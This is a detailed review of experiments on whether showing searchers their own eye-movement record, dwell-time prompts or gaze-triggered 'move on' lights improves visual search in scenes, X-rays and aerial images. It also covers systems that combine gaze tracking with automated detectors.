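In *You think you know where you looked?* (Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe, 2016), people did no better when they clicked where they remembered looking than when they guessed where somebody else had looked. Participants searched natural and artificial scenes or looked for changes in them. They had to recall their fixations on only a quarter of the trials, so they had little reason to memorise them.

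Kok, Aizenman and colleagues (2017), in *Even if I showed you where you looked*, repeated the test with 17 people who searched crowded cartoon scenes for three seconds. Circles drawn around the real and reported fixations overlapped by 26 percent, compared with 21 percent expected by chance and a best possible score of about 66 percent. On half of the trials, a bright spotlight 7.5° across followed the person's gaze while the rest of the scene was dimmer. This raised the overlap to only 28 percent, so people hardly remember where they have looked, even just after watching a light move there.

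People also have trouble recognising their own eye movements. Jarrett (2016), in *It's surprisingly difficult to introspect about your own eye movements*, describes three experiments by Alasdair Clarke and others. In one, 32 people searched 28 cartoon scenes and later saw each scene with a gaze path drawn over it. They could barely tell whether the path was their own or someone else's, especially when the other person had been looking for the same target. In another, people assumed that they had looked directly at any object they could name, even when they had not. An analyst who remembers the barn may therefore be sure that she inspected it, although she saw it only in her peripheral vision while looking at the crossroads.

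Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Where have eye been?*, found in three experiments that people could pick out their own fixations more often than chance. They did much worse when the alternative was another viewer's fixations on the same picture, which suggests that they relied partly on knowing which parts of a picture are worth looking at.

People's eyes tend to avoid places they have just visited, even when they aren't aware of it, so poor recall doesn't prove that people search wastefully. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* (Drew and Williams, 2017) describes a 2005 experiment by Dickinson and Zelinsky that tested this by deleting each item once a person had fixated it. Deleting the items should speed up the search if people have no memory of the ones they have rejected, but it did not help.

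### Six experiments with a shaded grid

Drew and Williams nevertheless expected feedback to help, because radiologists never fixate about a third of the nodules they miss in lung cancer screening. They had 109 people look for a faint red or blue shape, about 1.25° by 0.66°, behind a semi-opaque image. The images were busy outdoor photographs in five of the six experiments and artificial mammogram textures in the other. Participants clicked on the target or on a "no target" box. The software divided each image into 24 cells and recorded how long participants looked at each.

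The feedback took three forms:

- **On request (experiments 1 to 3).** Holding down a key laid a translucent red grid over the image. In one version, the red faded from a cell as the person looked at it, so unvisited cells stood out. In the other, the red built up in the cells that the person had visited.
- **Compulsory (experiment 4).** Grey rectangles covered the whole image from the start, and each one faded as the eyes rested on it.
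- **Reminder (experiments 5 and 6).** After the person had answered, a new screen showed only the ten cells she had looked at least, and she could change her answer.

| Experiment | Images with a target | Hits without feedback | Hits with feedback | False alarms without feedback | False alarms with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on request | 25% | 55% | 53% (unvisited red), 49% (visited red) | 9% | 8%, 8% |
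| 2, on request, textures | 25% | 90% | 91%, 90% | 2% | 1%, 2% |
| 3, on request | 50% | 77% | 78%, 76% | 4% | 3%, 3% |
| 4, compulsory | 25% | 58% | 56% | 5% | 5% |
| 5, reminder | 25% | 71% | 80% | 5% | 2% |
| 6, reminder | 50% | 86% | 87% | 2% | 3% |

Some of these figures differ from the paper's table, which contains errors. For experiment 5, that table lists hit rates of 80 percent without feedback and 71 percent with feedback. But the text gives 71 percent as the rate without feedback, and the accuracy scores (hits minus false alarms) match only if the two columns are swapped. The false-alarm rates printed for experiment 2 are also impossible, so the table above uses the rates implied by the accuracy scores. The paper gives two different prevalences for experiment 3, 50 percent in the overview and 25 percent in the discussion.

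On-request feedback changed neither accuracy nor response time. Some people seldom pressed the key to request it, but those who pressed it often did no better. In the second experiment, people already found 90 percent of the targets, so accuracy had little room to improve. The compulsory masks made people much slower but no more accurate, similar to the effect of the "speeding tickets" in simulated baggage searches.

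Only Experiment 5 showed a reliable gain, with hits minus false alarms rising from 66 to 79 percent (P = 0.004). The reminder was meant to help people find targets in cells they had neglected, but such finds can explain at most about 4 of the 9 points by which the hit rate rose. The target's cell was among the ten highlighted ones on only about 8 percent of the trials with a target, and people found just 46 percent of those targets. The same figures imply that about four in five of the remaining misses were in cells that the person had looked at more than most.

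Drew and Williams conclude that the gain was probably a false positive, but six tests of a useless aid would produce a P-value of 0.004 or lower in at least one only about 2 percent of the time. Experiment 6 found no gain, but it doubled the prevalence, and people were already finding 86 percent of the targets without help. The reminder screen also let people change their answers. If the blocks without feedback did not, some of the gain could have come from correcting slips like those Fleck and Mitroff found. Either way, the reminder does not seem to have helped by showing people where they had not looked.

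### Revealing, greying out and automatic uncovering

Peltier and Becker ran four experiments with 369 students, in which the target was present in 10 percent of trials. Some students searched with feedback and others searched without it. The first three experiments used scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, in which one small figure hides in a dense crowd. An invisible grid divided each scene into 48 regions of 5.7° by 4.7°, and Waldo appeared in nine of the 90 trials.

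In the first experiment, a see-through grey layer covered the scene and disappeared from each region once the eyes landed there. In the second, the scene began in full colour, and each region turned grey when the eyes left it. The third used no eye tracker and uncovered the regions in reading order, one every 540 milliseconds. The fourth compared revealing regions with greying them out in a search for a T among Ls, with one letter in each of 24 regions.

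| Feedback | Corrected accuracy without feedback | Corrected accuracy with feedback | Time to answer "absent" without feedback | Time to answer "absent" with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldo, revealed when fixated | 50.1% | 63.9% | 30.8 s | 37.8 s |
| Waldo, greyed out after viewing | 56.7% | 43.4% | 29.8 s | 19.4 s |
| Waldo, uncovered automatically | 49.1% | 32.1% | 28.1 s | 28.0 s |
| Letters, revealed when fixated | 32.4% | 30.5% | 5.5 s | 6.9 s |
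| Letters, greyed out after viewing | 32.4% | 29.0% | 5.5 s | 6.4 s |

Corrected accuracy is again the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. In the first experiment, people visited more regions before answering "absent", took seven seconds longer and found more Waldos, as one would expect if the feedback raised the quitting threshold. Greying out regions made people stop ten seconds sooner and find fewer Waldos.

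When regions were uncovered automatically, people took as long as the group without feedback but did much worse. The last region appeared after about 26 seconds, and people answered "absent" at 28 seconds on average, so many of them may have followed the uncovering to the end. At 540 milliseconds per region, they had time for one or two fixations on each region of the crowd.

In the letter search, revealing made "absent" answers 1.4 seconds slower without improving accuracy. The hit rate rose by two points, but false alarms rose by four. Greying out the letters had no reliable effect on accuracy or time.

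The Waldo results are less solid than the differences suggest. Each student had only nine chances to find Waldo, so one more miss lowered that student's hit rate by 11 points. The groups without feedback in the first two experiments did the same task, yet their corrected accuracy differed by almost seven points, about half of the gain or loss that feedback seemed to produce. Peltier and Becker call the statistical evidence for the first two effects weak and no longer recommend the method.

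### Why a visited region may still hide a target

A region loses its shading, or turns grey, after a single fixation. But a region of a Waldo scene contains many figures and is probably larger than the useful field of view for finding one of them. If someone looks at one figure and moves on, the display marks the whole region as inspected even though they have not searched the rest.

Greying out therefore also discourages second looks. Peltier and Becker found that with this feedback people looked again at 13 percent of the regions, compared with 30 percent without it. Searchers often find a target only when their eyes return to the area, so Peltier and Becker suspected that the drop in second looks explained the harm. They tested this with the letter search, in which each region has a single letter and so nothing else to overlook. The harm largely disappeared, which fits their explanation,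 but the feedback still gave no benefit.

Even perfect feedback could prevent only some misses, because people also look at targets without recognising them. Suppose an analyst searches 100 images that each contain one vehicle. She finds 70 vehicles, looks at another 20 without recognising them, and never looks at the last ten. She therefore recognises 78 percent of the 90 vehicles she looks at. If shading led her to look at the last ten, she would find about eight more, assuming that they are as easy to recognise as the rest and that looking in more places doesn't make her hurry.

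A gain of eight points would be worthwhile but hard to detect. In Drew and Williams's first experiment, 15 people each saw 12 targets per kind of feedback. If the trials were independent, the difference between two conditions would be uncertain by about ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed such a gain. It is less likely that all five experiments that found no benefit missed one. In each of them, the data were between 4.6 and 6.1 times more likely if feedback made no difference than if it did.

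The feedback also does little to change the reasons people stop early. It shows them which places they have not searched, but it does not make a target there any more likely. In the letter search without feedback, people found about 35 percent of the Ts. By the formula for the chance that a target remains, an "absent" answer was still right about 93 percent of the time, because only one display in ten had a T. With revealing, people took 6.9 seconds to answer "absent", enough time for about 21 fixations on 24 letters. Many probably stopped while some letters were still grey, and those who expected no target there had little reason to look.

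People may also have good reasons to skip places, since some areas of an outdoor scene are more likely to hold a target or easier to check from a distance. Drew and Williams think these natural preferences worked against their grid. They suggest software that combines the gaze record with knowledge of where targets occur, so that, for example, it would not send a soldier to look for a roadside bomb in a pond. Such software would sometimes misjudge the scene. They also mention gaze-based advice on when to stop, and feedback on how systematically people search, because airport screeners who take a more consistent time per bag tend to be better at finding targets.

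### Second looks at places that held the eyes

A display can also use the gaze record to mark the places where the searcher looked longest. The analyst fixated the vehicle in the farmyard three times for 800 milliseconds and still rejected it, so shading the regions she had not inspected would not have helped her. Circling the farmyard might have, by prompting her to reconsider it.

Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski (1990) tested prompts that show readers where they looked for a long time, and Donovan and others (2008) tested them with lung nodules. Long looks can mark places that a reader considered suspicious without being aware of it, although eyes also linger when the mind wanders. Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, report that readers performed better with such prompts in both studies and in another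 led by Krupinski, but that showing readers which areas they have searched often brings no benefit.

The dwell times that Manning and colleagues recorded give an idea of how useful the prompts could be. Suppose a reader considers five normal places in each chest X-ray. Like their radiologists, she misses 27 percent of the nodules and looks for more than a second at 65 percent of the missed nodules and 20 percent of the normal places. The software prompts her to look again at every place she looked at for more than a second but did not report.

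| In 1,000 X-rays | Half have a nodule | 1% have a nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules missed | 135 | 2.7 |
| Prompts on missed nodules | 88 | 1.8 |
| Prompts on normal places | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of prompts on a nodule | 8% | 0.2% |

In a laboratory test in which half of the images have a nodule, one prompt in 12 would be worth following. If 1 percent of images had one, about one prompt in 570 would be worth following, and the reader might soon dismiss them all. The gains Kok and colleagues report may therefore not carry over to screening. A longer time limit would reduce false prompts but would also leave out more of the missed nodules.

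A prompt of this kind gives the reader no information about the image beyond what she saw herself, but another person's gaze can. *Viewing Another Person's Eye Movements* (2010) reported that both novice and experienced radiographers found lung nodules better when they saw where another person had searched, whether that person was a novice radiographer or an expert radiologist. Another person's fixations may help in the same way as a second reader, by falling on places the first reader would have passed over.

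### A trial with medical students

Kok and colleagues compared the two kinds of gaze display in 2024. They taught 78 medical students how to find lung nodules and had them practise on 16 chest X-rays, half of which contained a nodule. After each X-ray, one group saw which areas they had looked at for at least a tenth of a second (a search display), and another saw which areas they had looked at for at least a full second (a decision display). A third group saw only the X-ray and their own answer. None of the students were told whether their answers were right. All of them then took a test of ten X-rays without a gaze display.

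| Measure | No display | Search display | Decision display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 28.8% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| Correct during practice | 63.5% | 61.1% | 52.6% |
| Correct on the final test | 69.2% | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Share of image covered on the final test | 40.6% | 46.9% | 42.5% |

All three groups improved a great deal, but the group without a display scored highest. The differences on the final test are too uncertain to show that the displays did harm, and there is no sign that they helped. The displays also didn't help students judge how well they were doing.

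The search displays had almost nothing to correct because the instruction had taught every student to look over the whole lung. Kok and colleagues found only one nodule during practice, and two in the final test, that a student had never fixated. How much of the image students covered was unrelated to their scores. Still, 17 of the 26 students who saw search displays said they had used them for information about their search. Those with accurate eye-tracking data also rated the search displays more useful than the other group rated the decision displays, so people may well like an aid that does not improve their accuracy.

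Only four of the 26 students with decision displays used them to reconsider their decisions, and four others took them as a record of where they had searched, despite the written instructions. Experienced radiologists might interpret the same display differently. Earlier studies measured how well people read an image with the prompts in front of them, whereas Kok and colleagues showed students each display after they had marked the X-ray, then asked them to judge again whether their answer was correct. The students changed that judgement in 9.7 percent of cases, although their first judgements were right only 58 percent of the time.

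## An aid that uses gaze to advise when to move on

Drew and Williams suggested that software could use the gaze record to advise people when to stop, instead of showing them where they have looked. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (Deza, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes such an aid for people searching a series of aerial images. Each image comes with a red square and the word "Explore", which change to a green square and "Move On" once the software estimates that further looking would add little. The aid does not mark targets. It was meant to keep people from stopping too early or searching empty images for too long.

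Searchers watched short clips of simulated landscapes, filmed from above by a slowly circling camera. Half of the clips contained a person, and half of those people held a weapon. Searchers rated how sure they were that a clip contained a person, and then that it contained a weapon.

### Measuring how accuracy grows during a search

The software needs data on how quickly accuracy improves, so the researchers measured this first. Thirteen people kept their eyes on a cross while a clip appeared for between 0.1 and 1.6 seconds, with any person in it 1°, 4°, 9° or 15° from the cross. Their answers show how detectable a person or a weapon is at each distance. In a second experiment, 11 people moved their eyes freely for between 0.2 and 3.2 seconds.

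Deza and colleagues then fitted curves to the free searches for each combination of three zoom levels and three clutter levels. Two of the curves have the form

d'(x) = α (1 − e^(−βx))

where x is either the search time or the number of eye movements, α is the highest d' that people reach, and β determines how quickly they approach it. The software converts d' into the proportion of correct answers, PC:

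PC = m Φ(d' − λ) + n Φ(λ)

Here m is the share of images with a target and n is the share without one. The criterion, λ, is measured from the average evidence in images without a target, and Φ gives the proportion of the standard bell curve that lies below a given position.

A third curve relates accuracy to a score for the scanpath, the sequence of places the eyes visited. For each fixation, the software estimates d' at every point in the image from how long the fixation lasted and how far it was from that point. To get the score, it adds up the estimates at each point over all fixations, then averages these totals over the image.

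Suppose that for one kind of image α is 3, β is 1 per second, half of the images contain a weapon, and people raise a false alarm on 10 percent of the others, so λ is 1.28.

| Search time | d' | Correct answers | Weapons found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.18 | 68% | 46% |
| 1 s | 1.90 | 82% | 73% |
| 2 s | 2.59 | 90% | 91% |
| 3 s | 2.85 | 92% | 94% |
| No limit | 3.00 | 93% | 96% |

The third second adds two points of accuracy, and all the time after that adds only one more.

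### When the light turns green

The software compares each estimate with the ceiling of its curve, PCmax, and applies the rule

Pr(PCmax − PC < ε) > η

with ε set to 0.02 and η to 0.025. The light turns green when the rule holds for search time, for eye movements and for the scanpath score. It never turns red again for that image.

The value of η makes this rule more lenient than it looks. The light needs only a 2.5 percent chance that accuracy is already within two points of the ceiling. If σ is the standard error of the curve, the rule amounts to

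PCmax − PC < ε + 1.96σ

With a σ of three percentage points, the gap in the example can be as large as 7.9 points, so the time condition is met after 1.2 seconds, when accuracy is 85 percent. With a σ of one point, it is met after 1.7 seconds, at 89 percent. The light therefore turns green sooner when the curve is poorly measured, even though uncertainty seems like a reason to keep looking.

The proportion of correct answers also understates the loss. If the searcher stopped at 1.2 seconds, she would find 80 percent of the weapons, compared with 96 percent if she kept going. This gap is twice the gap in accuracy because half of the images contain no weapon. Deza and colleagues chose η after trying one aggressive and one conservative version of the aid, so the value of η is a matter of judgement and easy to change.

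The scanpath score has a different weakness. Each fixation adds almost the same amount to it wherever the fixation lands, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The researchers included the score because a person who fixates only on one small area has probably searched less well than one who spreads her fixations out, but ten fixations on the crossroads would count about as much as ten spread over the whole image. They might even count for more if the crossroads were in the middle, because part of the area around a fixation near the edge lies outside the image. The probabilistic useful field that Wolfe and colleagues used for mammograms avoids this problem because repeated looks at the same place add less and less.

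A separate exploration map does take account of where the searcher has looked, by highlighting cluttered regions she has not inspected. It appears only if she asks to move on while the light is red, and only for about 120 milliseconds, less than a typical fixation. People asked for it on about one in five images, and more than half said informally that it was not useful or that it confused them. Once the light is green, nothing warns the searcher about places she has not looked, such as under trees.

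### Eighteen searchers with and without the light

Deza and colleagues tested the aid on 18 new people, who each searched for 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes without it. Half used the aid first. Participants were told to complete as many images as possible without sacrificing accuracy and to treat the square as a stoplight, though they could move on earlier if confident. In the unaided session, the software ran invisibly so the researchers could tell when the square would have turned green.

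| Measure | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Images completed in 20 minutes | 54.3 | 57.9 |
| Search time per image | 2.88 s | 1.94 s |
| People found | 96.4% | 96.9% |
| Weapons found | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| False alarms for people | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| False alarms for weapons | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| Time from green light to end of search | 2.70 s | 1.10 s |

Searches were about 1.5 times as fast, but people completed only 7 percent more images. At 54 images in 20 minutes, each image took 22 seconds, and people spent less than three of those searching. They spent the rest on the ratings and on fixating the cross that started each clip. Analysts who spend most of their time searching could gain more.

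The size of the time saving is uncertain because the reported statistics disagree. The saving is 0.94 seconds in the table but 0.31 seconds (standard deviation 1.36) in the text. For 18 people, the figures in the text would give a t value of about 1, which is not significant, instead of the reported 2.6. The increase in completed images does not have this problem.

The claim that the aid preserved accuracy rests on paired t-tests that found no significant difference in hits or false alarms. A non-significant result does not show that two conditions are equal, and the researchers did not set a margin for an acceptable loss. Each person saw only about 14 armed people per session, so one miss changed the hit rate by about seven percentage points. From the reported mean and standard deviation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in weapons found runs from a loss of about 3 points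 to a gain of about 9. The aid could therefore have caused a small loss, but a large one is unlikely.

The study compared the aid only with unaided search. Adding a light that turned green after a fixed time, regardless of gaze, would have shown whether tracking gaze mattered. People may simply hurry when they see a light that is about to change. Two or three participants said they felt pressure to finish before the light changed, and the researchers think some were trying to beat it.

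People showed little sign of obeying the light too quickly. On average, they kept searching for 1.1 seconds after it turned green. The degrees of freedom in the tests also suggest that it turned green, visibly or not, in only about 1,190 of some 2,020 searches. People therefore often finished first, perhaps because they had found the target. But the experiment was short, and with practice people may stop making the extra check, as they may with cues that are usually right.

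### Rare, unfamiliar and unexpected targets

The aid's curves describe an average person looking for one type of target. In the example, someone who gathers evidence half as fast would find only 54 percent of the weapons by 1.2 seconds, but the time condition would still be met at the same moment. Measuring the curves is also laborious. The forced-fixation experiment alone took 13 people about 12 hours each. The researchers also supplied the clutter level themselves instead of having the software work it out.

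Deza and colleagues based the light on the weapon curve because weapons take longer to detect than people, and they expected that the person curve would make searchers miss weapons. A curve based on vehicles in the open would likewise make searchers miss a vehicle half hidden under trees. There is no curve for a target that nobody expected, so if the nuclear device from Yeh and colleagues' experiment were in the image, the light would still turn green when further looking was unlikely to reveal a weapon.

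Rare targets create a problem for the rule. Deza and colleagues argue that the aid could adapt to lower prevalence by using the criterion that gives the most correct answers. But if 1 percent of images contain a weapon, a searcher who always answers "absent" is right 99 percent of the time. Her accuracy is within two points of the ceiling before she looks at anything, so the rule would allow a green light almost at once. A rule based on the share of targets found would avoid this. The researchers did not test the aid with rare targets or with several targets in an image, which they say might need further curves.

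### Adding a detector to the gaze record

Deza and colleagues also suggest using their model for the opposite purpose, to warn people who search too little because they have a detection aid. A later experiment shows why such warnings might be useful. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019) had 120 people look for armed people in scenes with 20 figures. In some sessions, a real detector drew red boxes around figures it classed as armed and blue boxes around the others. The boxes reduced false alarms but did not reliably change the share of targets that people missed without ever fixating them. The detector did not use the gaze recordings.

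In *Did you miss it?*, Aresta, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) combined eye tracking with an automated nodule detector. Four radiology interns searched 20 lung CT scans containing 42 nodules while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The software added up how long each intern had looked near each place the detector had marked, then kept only the marks in places that had received less than 10 percent of the reading time.

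The interns found 67 percent of the nodules on average, and the detector found 69 percent. Adding all the detector's marks to one intern's raised the share found by 11 percentage points without more false positives, while adding a second intern's marks raised it by 13 points with 76 percent more false positives. The gain from the detector remained significant when only its marks in little-viewed places counted. But the interns never saw the detector's marks. The researchers combined the marks afterwards, which assumes that an intern would accept every correct one.

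In an average reading, which lasted 181 seconds, a place could receive up to 18 seconds of gaze and still count as "little-viewed". The interns spent between 4 and 8 percent of their reading time near the nodules they missed, or very roughly 8 to 15 seconds. Aresta and colleagues attribute misses of conspicuous nodules mainly to too little fixation, but these averages suggest that the interns often looked near the nodules for some time.

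A stricter filter would shorten the review but lose many of the useful marks. Suppose that, as in the shading example, the analyst finds 70 of 100 vehicles and never looks at ten others, but the vehicles are spread over 1,000 images. A detector marks 90 percent of the vehicles and three other places per image, and she leaves 30 percent of each image unviewed.

| Marks shown after her search | On vehicles she missed | On other places |
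|---|---|---|
| All marks | 27 | 3,000 |
| Only marks in unvisited places | 9 | 900 |

The filter removes 70 percent of the false marks but also two thirds of the useful ones, so about one mark in a hundred is useful with or without it. It would remove more false marks if the analyst had already looked at most of the places that resemble vehicles, because fewer false marks would then lie in the parts she hadn't looked at. It also has an advantage over marks that always appear after a first search, because it shows her more marks if she searches less in the expectation of help.

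Other systems use gaze to address different kinds of misses. Khosravan, Celik and colleagues (2018), in *A Collaborative Computer Aided Diagnosis (C-CAD) System*, used a neural network to judge only the regions that had held a radiologist's attention. It could help with places she had looked at and misjudged, but not with places she had skipped. The researchers recorded the gaze of three radiologists, but the reported accuracy of 97 percent is for the network alone, on image samples from a public collection.

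Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis*, present a system that compares a chest X-ray with the radiologist's report and gaze, then alerts the radiologist to possible omissions. They tested it by deleting or negating 93 of the 332 findings in existing reports. The system recovered 71 of the 93 and gave nine false alerts. If a tenth as many findings had been missing, the same rates would give about seven useful alerts and nine false ones.

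The gaze in this test came from radiologists who had noticed and reported the findings that the researchers later removed. The system uses a radiologist's fixations to locate a missed finding, but a radiologist who really overlooks one may look at it for less time or not at all. No radiologist received the referrals during a reading, and the researchers counted every correct referral as accepted.

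GazeX, the model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), learned from many radiologists' gaze which regions they tend to inspect. In one case, it identified a shadow behind the heart that only one of the radiologists had reported. It made nearly as many correct findings as three of the radiologists and more than a fourth radiologist. The comparison used existing readings, so it does not show whether a radiologist would find more with the model's help.

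An aid that follows gaze live also depends on the tracker working throughout. *GazeRIB* (2026), which also trains models on gaze, used chest X-ray recordings in which calibration failures and incomplete sessions left some readers with fewer usable readings than others. If a tracker lost the analyst's eyes for part of a search, a gaze filter would treat places she inspected then as unvisited and show her unnecessary marks. The attention allocation aid would count too few eye movements and might keep its light red for too long.
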